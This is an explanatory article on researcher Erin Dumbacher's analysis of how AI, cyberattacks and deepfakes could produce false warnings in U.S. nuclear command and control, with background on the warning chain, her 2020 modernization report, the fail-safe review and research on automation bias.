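# Erin Dumbacher on AI Risks to Nuclear Command and Control

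## Who is Erin Dumbacher, and how does a nuclear warning reach the president?

Erin D. Dumbacher is an American researcher on nuclear weapons and emerging technology, and the Stanton nuclear security senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank and membership organization. Her central claim is that people must control the information that leads to a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself. The United States has already said that a human being will make the final decision on using a nuclear weapon. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, an article for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Dumbacher (2025) wants Washington to reaffirm that, but she worries more about the minutes before that decision, when AI could distort what the president's advisers see and pass on. Even with a human making the final decision, a president could order a strike because of a false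 warning.

### Career

Dumbacher grew up in Huntsville, Alabama, a center of NASA rocket engineering and Army missile defense. Her grandfather worked on the original Patriot missile battery and her father on rocket propulsion. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy* (2025), she said the engineering interested her less than the politics and diplomacy around it. As a student she interned for Huntsville's congressman and helped with space and missile defense appropriations.

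Dumbacher graduated in January 2007 and went into business research. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's staff biography, *Erin Dumbacher*, she worked from 2007 to 2012 at Atlantic Media, then the publisher of *The Atlantic*. She ran surveys, focus groups and interviews there on how people in politics were taking up digital technology. In 2010 a Fulbright fellowship took her to Tallinn to study information technology's role in Estonia's transition from communism, and she began working on cybersecurity during that stay. She later directed research at CEB, an advisory firm that is now Gartner, where her subjects included how companies adopt automation. Her master's thesis at Johns Hopkins University applied models from nuclear arms control to cyber issues.

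The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, hired her in 2017. She says NTI took a chance on her, since other candidates would have had more nuclear experience. Her first job was to manage the Nuclear Security Index, a ranking of nuclear security conditions that she says covered 192 countries. She learned the field's jargon in that job, then moved to cyber and emerging technology. She and her colleague Page Stoutland wrote a 2020 report on digital tools in U.S. nuclear weapons systems. CFR credits the report with leading Congress to require a fail-safe review, an independent check of the safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized use.

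From NTI she moved to In-Q-Tel, which uses seed money from the U.S. intelligence community to invest in technology companies. Her work there showed her the progress and limits of commercial technology, which she explained to policymakers. In 2024 a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) fellowship placed her in the Pentagon, in an office under the undersecretary of defense for policy. She advised senior leaders on budgets for major weapons programs and covered nuclear weapons, space and non-kinetic capabilities, so she saw nuclear modernization from the buyer's side. According to CFR's *Erin D. Dumbacher* page, she also drafted the commitment on AI and nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made.

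The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) then made her its first Stanton senior fellow. The University of Maryland's notice for her CISSM talk, *Emerging Technologies and Escalation*, also lists her as director of CFR's Defense and National Security program. AI is only one of her subjects. Her 2026 pieces for CFR dealt with the end of the New START arms treaty, talks with Iran and a Saudi nuclear deal.

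### The false alarm of 1983

Dumbacher starts with a 1983 case in which a Soviet early warning system wrongly indicated that a U.S. nuclear strike was under way. Stanislav Petrov, the supervisor on duty, judged the alarm false. Dumbacher writes that if he had not, Soviet leaders would have had reason to fire their own weapons at the United States.

Petrov's job was to say whether a warning was real, while the power to launch lay with the Soviet leadership. The human judgment that averted a disaster therefore came at the information stage, well before anyone faced a decision to fire. A rule that covered only the final decision would not have protected his role. The United States has people in similar jobs, and Dumbacher's argument depends on what they do.

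### From heat plume to conference call

The U.S. nuclear command, control and communications system, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of an attack, inform the president and carry orders to the forces. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how NC3 would handle an incoming missile.

Satellites give the first warning of a missile launch. Their infrared sensors detect the heat from a large rocket engine almost at once, anywhere on Earth. Ground stations process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which the United States runs jointly with Canada; U.S. Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

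Officers at NORAD and Strategic Command then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. This first assessment can come within minutes of launch. Whether it goes further depends on their confidence, on other intelligence, and on whether the United States is already in a crisis with the country concerned. A crisis makes a real attack more likely, but it also makes people more likely to believe a false alarm.

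The next step is radar at five ground sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, with a range of about 3,000 miles. These sites could detect an intercontinental missile in mid-flight roughly 10 minutes after launch, depending on where it came from, and they estimate where it will land.

Waiting for radar allows a different kind of instrument to check the warning. The official term, given in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3, is "dual phenomenology", which means drawing on two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. Infrared sensors detect heat, while radar bounces radio waves off solid objects, so something that fools the first, such as a bright source that resembles a rocket plume, should not fool the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind of sensor gave a false alarm on one day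 in a thousand. If the faults were unrelated, both would err on the same day only once in a million days. The protection depends on that independence, though, and a further system combines the two streams of data into a single assessment for the president and military leaders. An error at that point could undo the benefit of having two sensors.

According to Dumbacher, besides the sensor data, officials would check satellite data for activity at known military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, and even social media and foreign news. Military officers, civil servants and political appointees then choose what to pass up the chain and how to present it.

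Meanwhile, more people are joining a conference call. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, described to Knight-Boyle a "graduated set of activities" in which advisers try to confirm what is happening and steadily more senior people join, with the president last. In a sudden, massive attack, the duty officers would probably bring in the president immediately. Some people with experience of the process say that reaching the president could be as informal as calling the president's cell phone, but Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, insist on a formal procedure in which the Pentagon command center contacts the White House Military Office, which puts the president on a secure line.

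### The decision and the order

The emergency conference is for working out what is happening. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon command center opens a more formal decision conference. A military aide who is always near the president carries the "football", a briefcase of about 40 pounds that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for a fast decision, so planners cut it down to a version that a former aide to Bill Clinton compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president may choose a prepared plan, ask Strategic Command for a new one, or do nothing.

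To give an order, the president proves his or her identity with codes from a laminated card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon command center then sends coded messages to missile silo and submarine crews and to other commands. If an attack disables the ground centers, aircraft can take over. One of them, the E-6B, can relay orders to submarines and launch land-based missiles itself. No one can recall a missile after launch.

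Only the president can give this order, an arrangement known as sole authority. It began in August 1945, when Harry Truman learned that the military planned to drop a third atomic bomb on Japan and told commanders to use no more without his explicit approval. His National Security Council put the rule in writing in 1948. The president does not have to consult anyone, and an order stands even if every adviser objects.

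It is less clear how far the president would decide alone in practice. Kos and Gibbons (2025), in *A Sobering Duty*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argue that the president would have to confer with advisers before any order, because they must authenticate the president's instructions, and that this gives them room to offer alternatives. Officers also have a duty to refuse illegal orders. But Knight-Boyle writes that some top advisers might be out of reach in an emergency, and that the president can ignore the rest. The dispute matters less for Dumbacher's purposes, because if the warning is false, the advisers probably believe it too, and an order to respond to what looks like a nuclear attack would not seem obviously illegal to anyone.

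### Half an hour, and whether to use it

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. Radar can confirm the launch only after about 10 minutes, which leaves about 20 for the briefing, the president's decision, authentication and the transmission of orders. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would leave less time.

The time limit is so pressing because of launch on warning, the practice of firing after detecting an attack but before it lands. Both U.S. and Russian forces are prepared to do it. Land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations, so a president who waits may lose them, but a president who launches on warning is relying entirely on that warning. Knight-Boyle notes that a president under this pressure might even launch before the ground radars had reported, in which case the second kind of sensor could not help prevent a mistaken launch.

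U.S. policy allows the president to wait until a weapon has struck the United States, when there is no doubt that an attack is real. Missile submarines at sea and airborne command posts make this possible because they are meant to survive a first strike and retaliate. Dumbacher relies heavily on this option, arguing that accuracy should come before speed if the country can retaliate after absorbing an attack. But presidents would have to choose to wait while advisers told them that missiles were minutes away, and former CIA director Michael Hayden has described the launch system as "designed for speed and decisiveness".

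Nuclear command and control has to meet what specialists call the always/never requirement. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. The two halves can conflict, because a lock or an extra check that makes an unauthorized launch harder can also slow an authorized one. A false warning can start a nuclear war without violating either half. If it persuades a president to fire, the codes are valid, the order is lawful on its face and the weapons work as designed. Dumbacher's insistence on the quality of information is an attempt to address this case.

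### The system under reconstruction

Dumbacher is making her argument while the Pentagon replaces much of its NC3 equipment. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250 NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many other military networks and sensors feed into these systems but don't count as NC3.

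The Congressional Research Service reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernizing NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) assigned $79 billion of that to modernizing command, control, communications and early warning, which leaves roughly half for running existing systems. The projected cost of all U.S. nuclear forces over the same decade is $946 billion, including $129 billion for possible cost overruns. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces still gave the $946 billion figure in April 2026.

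Warning satellites take a large share of the near-term spending. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $3.5 billion for missile warning and tracking from space and counted on another $9.4 billion from a separate budget law. A new generation of satellites will replace the current infrared ones, whose deployment began in 2011, and is meant to serve until a larger number of satellites is in place in lower orbits. More sensors will produce more data to sort within the same half hour. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop.

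## What did her 2020 report find about cyber and software risks in U.S. nuclear weapons?

In *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization* (2020), Dumbacher and Stoutland examined 46 programs to build or upgrade U.S. nuclear weapons and their supporting systems. They found that 41, or 89 percent, would add digital components, and 11, or 24 percent, would add automation or machine learning (software that derives its rules from data rather than from a programmer). They worried that the Pentagon and the Department of Energy were buying new systems faster than they were learning to secure them, but did not object to digital technology itself. Much of the existing equipment dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and its replacements were likely to be digital anyway.

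### What they counted

The study used no classified sources. Dumbacher and Stoutland reviewed budget requests for fiscal years 2020 and 2021 and noted each program's plans for digital or automated parts, its stated cybersecurity rules, and its stage of development. NTI also interviewed 17 specialists in defense, cybersecurity and nuclear technology in the spring and summer of 2020.

| | Programs adding digital components | Programs adding automation or machine learning |
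| --- | --- | --- |
| Navy | 8 of 8 (100%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Space Force | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Air Force | 23 of 25 (92%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Department of Energy | 4 of 7 (57%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| All programs | 41 of 46 (89%) | 11 of 46 (24%) |

The 89 percent figure measures how common digital parts are, not the danger they pose. A new cockpit monitor for a bomber and software that sorts missile warnings both count as digital upgrades. Dumbacher (2021), in *U.S. Nuclear Modernization*, an article for *War on the Rocks*, wrote that almost 90 percent of "weapons systems" would gain digital components. That wording is slightly imprecise, since she and Stoutland had counted budget programs, some of which are not weapons.

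A bigger problem with the 24 percent figure is that the sample leaves out many NC3 upgrades because they do not appear in the budget as separate programs. Dumbacher and Stoutland acknowledged this and cited an estimate that more than 150 NC3 systems needed modernizing or connecting to new equipment, over three times the size of their whole sample. By October 2024 the Congressional Research Service was citing a count of 204 systems, and its later figure is 250. Nobody can tell from the study what share of NC3 will use machine learning, the share that matters most for a false warning.

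The report also warns that the Department of Energy does much of its development at national laboratories and publishes less about it. The department's zero in the last column may partly reflect missing documents.

The timing of the programs supports the report's security concerns, because engineers have less freedom to fix a design late in development. Of 38 Defense Department programs still in research and development, 19 were in "operational system development", the last of seven budget categories, and none were in the three earliest. Public documents for at least four of the 46 programs described no program-specific cybersecurity protocols, and those programs relied on department-wide resources instead.

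### From backup power to early warning

Dumbacher and Stoutland drew an illustrative chart that plots the risk of an automated tool against its sophistication. They placed five uses on it by judgment because they thought the risks were too hard to quantify.

The report places backup power at the low end of the range of risks. Minuteman III missile sites had been switching between main and backup power unnecessarily, which wore out the parts. A new automatic unit would measure the incoming power and switch only when needed. If the unit failed, it could strain the equipment but would not affect the launch controls.

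Another group of tools helps with maintenance and purchasing. The Navy had used sensor data to order parts for its F/A-18 jets before failures occurred, which cut repair time by 45 percent. The report oddly groups this with a Navy project to analyze underwater sound, which might help the United States find an adversary's missile submarines in a crisis. A failure in the parts-ordering tool wastes money, but the submarine project, if it worked, could make another country fear for its ability to retaliate. A ranking based on cybersecurity and AI safety does not capture that risk.

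Planning tools are closer to the president's decision. Strategic Command's planning network helps staff prepare nuclear attack plans, and one part of it processes data on weapons effects and produces targeting recommendations. The command had sought automated tools to draw up courses of action, but it never awarded the contracts. At the time of the study, the effort had been delayed until January 2021, and people still appeared to be involved in the planning process.

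According to the report, more advanced machine learning in cyber defense and early warning could add risk. The Navy wanted software that could detect attacks on its networks, including its nuclear command networks, faster than people could. Such a tool might stop an intruder, but defenders would depend on its results, perhaps without understanding how it reached them.

The 2020 report, written two years before ChatGPT, discusses machine learning systems that classify images or find patterns in sensor data, and it calls the technology "fragile". A small change in the input could produce a wrong classification, and a system that worked in one setting could fail in another. Adversaries could craft data to fool a system, and its builders often could not explain its results. The report does not cover text and video generators, which figure heavily in Dumbacher's later work.

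The study found no plan for a "dead hand", a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had gone further and named nuclear command and control as the one area where he would pause before adding AI. Yet the budget requests already included machine learning for parts of NC3 that inform launch decisions.

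### FORGE, the ground system for new warning satellites

The clearest case was FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Its software would process data from the new infrared satellites before officers judge whether an attack is under way.

The Pentagon planned to use machine learning in FORGE to process warnings quickly, and to draw on more kinds of data than the old ground system could. An executive at Raytheon, which was building the software, compared it to a smartphone. Raytheon had made the operating system, and the Air Force, universities or small companies could write applications for it, each to handle a particular type of data. This flexibility also means somebody has to check every application an outsider writes.

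Supporters argued that faster processing would give the president more time to decide. Dumbacher and Stoutland accepted that machine learning might make warnings more reliable overall, but they feared a false alarm that nobody could explain. If officers cannot find out why the software classified a heat source as a missile, they have little basis for overruling it and little time to look for one.

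The 2020 report raises the question of when a person should verify the machine's reading of raw data but does not propose an answer. Every human check uses up some of the time that the software saved. FORGE would reduce the risk only if officers spent some of that saved time on checking.

The program was also under the kind of schedule pressure that worried them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had called the satellite schedule "highly aggressive and high risk" and warned that the ground system might not be ready when the first satellite was. To save work, officials planned to reuse software from the older satellites. In 2020 the Pentagon hoped to launch the first new satellites by 2025 and finish the set by 2029, but the new satellites had not yet replaced the old ones when the Pentagon drew up its fiscal 2026 budget request.

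### How a cyberattack could lead to nuclear use

The main cyber routes to disaster work by changing what leaders believe about an attack or about their own forces, and none requires a hacker to launch a missile. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), which came out of a dialogue between U.S. and Russian experts, contains fuller scenarios than the 2020 study.

A government that finds foreign code in its nuclear command network could conclude that the code was planted to disable its forces later, even though the intruder may only have wanted information. It could also blame the wrong country. During a crisis, either mistake might lead it to retaliate.

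If an attack cuts leaders' access to communications, they may doubt that they could send a launch order later, which gives them a reason to send one now. They may also be unable to call the other side to calm things down.

False data is the most direct route. An attacker could feed false signals to a sensor or corrupt the information further along the chain. This would be difficult in the U.S. system because the attacker would normally have to fool both satellites and radar, or reach the system that combines their data.

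Faulty parts can enter a weapon long before a crisis. The B61-12 nuclear bomb contained a commercial capacitor that cost about $5. It had worked in every system test, but officials feared it would not last 20 to 30 years. Dumbacher and Stoutland, drawing on GAO's work, put the resulting delay at almost two years and the extra cost at up to $700 million for the B61-12 alone. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021) described the delay only as more than a year. The case shows that a cheap part from an outside supplier could get far into a nuclear weapons program before anyone rejected it, and a saboteur could try to use the same path. It is not evidence of a cyber threat, because no one had attacked anything.

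Entanglement is the sharing of systems between nuclear and conventional missions. Nearly half the programs in the study would support both. In a conventional war, an enemy might disable a satellite to hide its conventional missiles, and U.S. leaders might conclude that the enemy was blinding them before a nuclear strike. The Pentagon's plan to link sensors and forces across the services, Joint All Domain Command and Control, would bring the missions closer together. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the new network and NC3 were "intertwined".

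Separating them completely would be expensive, and sharing has advantages. For instance, putting military sensors on commercial satellites could make it harder for an enemy to destroy all of America's early warning. Dumbacher and Stoutland therefore asked planners to choose entanglement deliberately rather than let it happen as a result of saving money.

Finally, doubts about the weapons can weaken deterrence even if no attack succeeds. Deterrence depends on leaders at home and abroad believing that the weapons meet the always/never requirement, and that belief weakens if U.S. leaders or an adversary suspect that someone has tampered with the weapons.

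### Does isolation from the internet solve the problem?

One objection is that nuclear command systems are not on the public internet. Some were so old that outsiders would have struggled to attack them. The system that carries launch orders to the forces, for example, used 1970s floppy disks until 2019.

Isolation helps, particularly against remote attackers with modest resources, but it offers little protection against a bad component from a supplier or false signals that reach a sensor from outside. The systems are also becoming less isolated. Dumbacher and Stoutland described the modernization as a move from floppy disks to networked systems, and FORGE's design depends on taking in data from more places.

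Most of Dumbacher and Stoutland's evidence that the Pentagon was unready concerns weapons in general. In 2018 GAO reported that testers had found serious vulnerabilities in weapons that program officials believed to be secure. Dumbacher also cited the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers got into government networks through a software supplier. These cases make it hard to trust official assurances, but neither involved a break-in to a U.S. nuclear command system, and they give no example of one. The likelihood of such an attack remains unknown. They argue for acting anyway because the possible loss is so large and because a system is much harder to secure after it enters service.

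### Thresholds and independent tests

The report's first recommendation was to treat digital security and reliability as seriously as cost, schedule and performance. The administration and Congress would agree on minimum thresholds that a program would have to meet at every acquisition milestone. The thresholds would cover intrusion, jamming and other loss of access, corrupted data, and faults that arise when engineers connect new tools to old systems. Automated tools would also have to be explainable. Independent testers would check each system before it entered service, and testing would continue afterward.

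The second recommendation was to design tests specifically for digital systems in nuclear weapons, because existing Pentagon procedures were not enough. Ordinary testing checks whether a product meets its requirements, but JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, had urged AI testers to go beyond the conditions designers expected and look for surprising failures. If a system could not meet the nuclear standard, Dumbacher and Stoutland wanted officials to seriously consider an alternative.

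They left the actual numbers to the government. For a backup power switch, engineers could choose an acceptable failure rate and test against it. Early warning is much harder to test because nobody has sensor data from a large nuclear attack. Testers would have to rely on simulations and ordinary missile launches, and data from those could differ from a real attack in ways the testers had not thought of.

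Addressing these risks also conflicts with the schedule for replacing old systems. In 2016, Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter argued that the choice was between replacing those systems and losing them. Dumbacher and Stoutland conceded that delay might be impossible in some cases and asked for more resources for those. In other cases, they were willing to accept delays or reduced performance. Their third recommendation asked officials to also reconsider nuclear policy and posture.

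### Talks with Russian experts

Better engineering in the United States cannot stop another government from misreading an intrusion. NTI brought U.S. and Russian experts together in Moscow in 2019 and continued the talks online in 2020 and 2021. The participants held no government posts during the talks, but some had held important ones before, including Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces.

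The Council on Foreign Relations calls Dumbacher the staff lead for the dialogue. The 2023 report includes her as a participant, and its acknowledgments list her among NTI's staff. This is consistent with the title but doesn't confirm it. The report does not name her as its author.

The proposals that came out of the talks included:

- The two countries would stay out of each other's nuclear command and warning systems, even for spying in peacetime.
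- Any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent would need approval from the same officials who can order nuclear use.
- Neither side would threaten a nuclear response to a cyberattack, with a possible exception for one that severely damaged nuclear command or warning.
- They would use their cyber hotline within hours of a suspected incident and share data on missile launches.

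The group also called for less entanglement, better cybersecurity and a fail-safe review in each country.

The ban on spying would remove the most likely source of a misunderstanding, but it is the hardest promise to check. NTI acknowledged that verification might be impossible, and a third country could still break in. NTI also argued that neither side would lose much useful intelligence, though intelligence agencies might well disagree.

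In 2000 the U.S. and Russian presidents agreed to set up a joint center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would exchange launch warning data around the clock. The project stalled over taxes, legal liability and Russian objections to U.S. missile defense. NTI proposed a virtual center instead, possibly including China, which would avoid some of the practical disputes but not the political ones. By the time the proposals came out in September 2023, Russia was at war in Ukraine, and NTI put more emphasis on steps each country could take alone.

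### Who got Congress to order a fail-safe review?

The most concrete result was the U.S. fail-safe review. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2021), Congress required the review in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, which the House passed on December 7, 2021, and the Senate passed on December 15.

CFR's claim that Dumbacher's report led to this requirement has some basis, since the report came out about a year earlier and covered the same dangers. But the report's three recommendations did not include a fail-safe review, and her 2021 article does not mention one.

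According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, NTI co-chairs Sam Nunn, a former senator, and Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, had championed the idea since early 2020, months before the report appeared. They argued for it again in *The Washington Post* in November 2021, shortly before the final votes. Much of the technical argument was older. An NTI study group that began in 2016 had concluded that the United States could not assume its nuclear systems were free of compromised digital parts. Stoutland and Samantha Pitts-Kiefer published the group's findings in 2018.

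The review is modeled on one from 1992. Andreasen (2024) recounts in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* that Nunn urged the George H. W. Bush administration to commission that earlier review, and that its panel, led by Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, backed more than 50 steps. The 2022 act requires the defense secretary to conduct the new review "in a manner similar to" the 1992 review.

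Much of the 1992 report remains classified, so outsiders can trace only a few of its effects. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) gives strong evidence that the report led the Pentagon to put coded locks on the nuclear weapons aboard its missile submarines, work it finished in 1996 or 1997. The panel also studied devices to destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, but there is little public information on what happened to that idea.

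Dumbacher's report probably helped the case for a fail-safe review by showing how much of the arsenal was going digital. Nunn and Moniz made the proposal and supplied most of the political influence behind it, with the 1992 review as a precedent. On its page about fail-safe reviews, NTI takes credit as an organization for working with Congress on the mandate, and its reading list omits the 2020 report. It would be safer to say that the report contributed to the mandate than that it led to it.

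The Biden administration committed to the review in its October 2022 nuclear policy statement. The review ended in 2024, and Congress received a briefing. NTI's account doesn't include the findings, so readers can't tell from it whether the reviewers adopted anything like Dumbacher and Stoutland's thresholds or tests.

Since 2023 NTI has tried to persuade other nuclear-armed states to conduct their own reviews. It has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. A country can review its own weapons without a treaty or foreign inspectors, so these reviews are easier to propose than arms control. NTI's list of workshop countries does not include Russia, which together with the United States holds roughly 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons.

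## How does she think AI could make a leader see an attack that is not there?

In her *Foreign Affairs* article of December 29, 2025, Dumbacher describes two ways AI could convince a president that an attack is under way when it isn't. Software that interprets satellite and radar data could report missiles that do not exist. Or a deepfake (a video, image or recording made or altered with AI) could spread on social media and lead officials to mistake a harmless event for an attack. She considers deepfakes "nearly as dangerous" as faulty warning software.

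### A false alarm that nobody can explain

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible launches, and thinks AI could improve how they process and verify information. Dumbacher worries that software that interprets the data could hallucinate an attack, presenting a false result as fact. Because such software is opaque, an officer in Petrov's position would have little basis for rejecting the alarm. The 2020 report had already raised this problem about FORGE.

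Dumbacher writes that the president's advisers might assume AI output is accurate, or at least entertain the possibility, if they lack training and procedures that account for AI's weaknesses. Advisers can do harm even if they don't believe the AI. If a few people on the conference call think it could be right, they will spend some of the available minutes discussing how to respond.

Dumbacher defines hallucination and spoofing together, as cases in which large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) predict wrong patterns or facts. But they are different problems, because a hallucination can happen when all the data is genuine, while spoofing requires someone to feed in false signals. The distinction matters for the remedy, since a better model might hallucinate less and still accept a convincing false signal. Software that sorts infrared readings also need not be a language model,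 and its mistakes would then be ordinary misclassifications. The president would receive the same false alarm in each case.

The false alarm could also come from outside the early warning system. She mentions an AI-supported intelligence platform that wrongly reports an enemy mobilization or an attack with a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

### No real attacks to learn from

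The lack of attack data makes early warning software hard to train as well as test. Dumbacher argues that the best AI systems use comprehensive data that people have cross-checked, but nobody has carried out a nuclear attack since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even those two attacks would be no help, since the bombs came from aircraft rather than missiles. Engineers would probably have to combine records of missile tests and space tracking with synthetic data generated by computer simulations.

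Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the same argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He warns that relying on simulated attacks increases the risk of an accident or a flaw in the algorithm.

Data is scarcer for some tasks than for others. Software can learn to recognize a rocket launch from many real ones, but it has no real examples from which to learn whether several launches are the start of a nuclear war. It would learn instead from simulations based on its designers' guesses about how an enemy might attack. It could then sound an alarm over an unusual test that resembled a simulation, or miss a real attack that looked different.

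The argument is somewhat weaker for false alarms, which are Dumbacher's main concern. Engineers have years of sensor data from days when nobody attacked, so they can measure how often the software would have raised a false alarm. But most of that data comes from peacetime, and a false alarm would be most dangerous during a serious nuclear crisis. Such crises have been few and unlike one another.

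Software of this kind often reports how confident it is, but Dumbacher lists inaccurate confidence assessments among the "significant technical hurdles". Engineers would normally test a claim of 95 percent confidence by comparing many such claims with what happened, but they cannot do that for nuclear attacks.

### How much should one alarm count?

Even an excellent detector would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. The following illustration is not Dumbacher's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given occasion is one in a million. The detector catches 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the occasions without one.

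In a million such occasions, there would be one real attack, which the detector would almost certainly catch, and about 1,000 false alarms. So after a single alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 0.1 percent. Someone who knows the detector is "99.9 percent accurate" might easily assume the alarm is 99.9 percent likely to be right.

Now suppose a second detector of the same quality also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first's. It would repeat only about one of the 1,000 false alarms and would almost certainly confirm the real attack. That leaves one real attack and one false alarm, so the chance of an attack is now about 50 percent.

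The same calculation is quicker with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, or 0.999 / 0.001 = 999. One alarm raises the odds from one in a million to roughly one in a thousand, and a second, independent alarm makes them roughly even.

If the second detector repeats the first one's mistake, the chance stays at 0.1 percent. Using AI to combine data creates this risk. Infrared satellites and radars rely on different physics, but their alarms would be less independent if the same model interpreted both, or if engineers trained two models on the same simulated attacks. Officials would then see two alarms, even though the second might add almost no evidence of an attack.

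### Do people defer to machines?

Dumbacher writes that research has found that people with an average familiarity with AI tend to defer to its output instead of checking it, even on national security matters. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Her claim closely matches the main finding of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

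Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see all of the plane's features clearly. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

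Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after about 20 percent of the AI's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. People who had done badly in practice rounds were also more likely to change their answers.

The results match the pattern Dumbacher describes, but "tend to defer" is too strong. Even when people switched most often, they kept their first answer three times out of four. The figures also include people who rightly accepted a correction, so they do not measure bias alone. When the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, participants followed a human adviser more often than an AI one.

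If right and wrong advice were equally common, about half of it would have agreed with the participant's first answer, leaving no reason to switch. People near the peak may therefore have switched about half the time when the AI contradicted them, which would strengthen Dumbacher's case.

The evidence on future officers is more reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares how 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, did on the same task with the results of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to its answer, against 18.2 percent for the comparison group. Cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training.

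Military education might explain the difference, but the experiment could not establish that. The cadets were also students in their early twenties, not warning officers. In the easier rounds, participants could use a guide to the aircraft to check the AI's answer against the picture. An officer with opaque warning software might have no comparable way to check its answer. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If warning software had worked well for years, officers might therefore find it especially hard to doubt when it failed.

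Crews operating real weapons have trusted automation both too much and too little. In 2003, errors by the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and operators' habit of relying on automated settings made matters worse. In 1988, the combat system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading and shot the plane down. Simply telling them to distrust the machine would not have prevented this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which also examines Army and Navy air defense, warns that even knowledgeable users can make obvious errors because of automation bias.

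### A fake video and a real missile

Deception in war is old, but convincing fakes used to be difficult to make. In January 2023, Byman, Gao and colleagues wrote in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that nearly any party to a conflict could now produce realistic fake audio, video and text of its opponent's leaders.

Such a fake could enter the nuclear decision process when officials check a warning against social media and foreign news. A president may also see it directly. Dumbacher imagines an American leader who has watched a deepfake and then mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or Chinese live-fire exercises for an attack on U.S. allies. In these cases the sensors work properly and the event is real, but the leader misinterprets it because of the deepfake.

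Dumbacher's two historical examples show that fakes of wartime leaders can spread widely and that some people believe them, but not that a fake can make a leader see an attack that is not there. In 2022, a few weeks after Russia's invasion, a deepfake showed Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023, another led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilization. Dumbacher does not claim that either deepfake changed a government's decision, and Ukraine kept fighting.

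There is better evidence that fakes reach people with nuclear authority. Dumbacher notes that Donald Trump sees deepfakes on a phone and sometimes reposts them. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), P. W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, says that U.S. and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. Reposting an image is very different from ordering a strike, but it means a fake can reach a president without any intelligence officer looking at it first.

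A deepfake video cannot change what an infrared satellite or a radar detects, which limits what it can do. If Russia tested a long-range missile, radar would be used to estimate where it was going to land, and a leader who had mistaken the test for an attack on the United States should soon learn otherwise. The correction might come too late if the president acted before the radar data arrived, but a video alone is unlikely to persuade the United States that hundreds of missiles are in the air.

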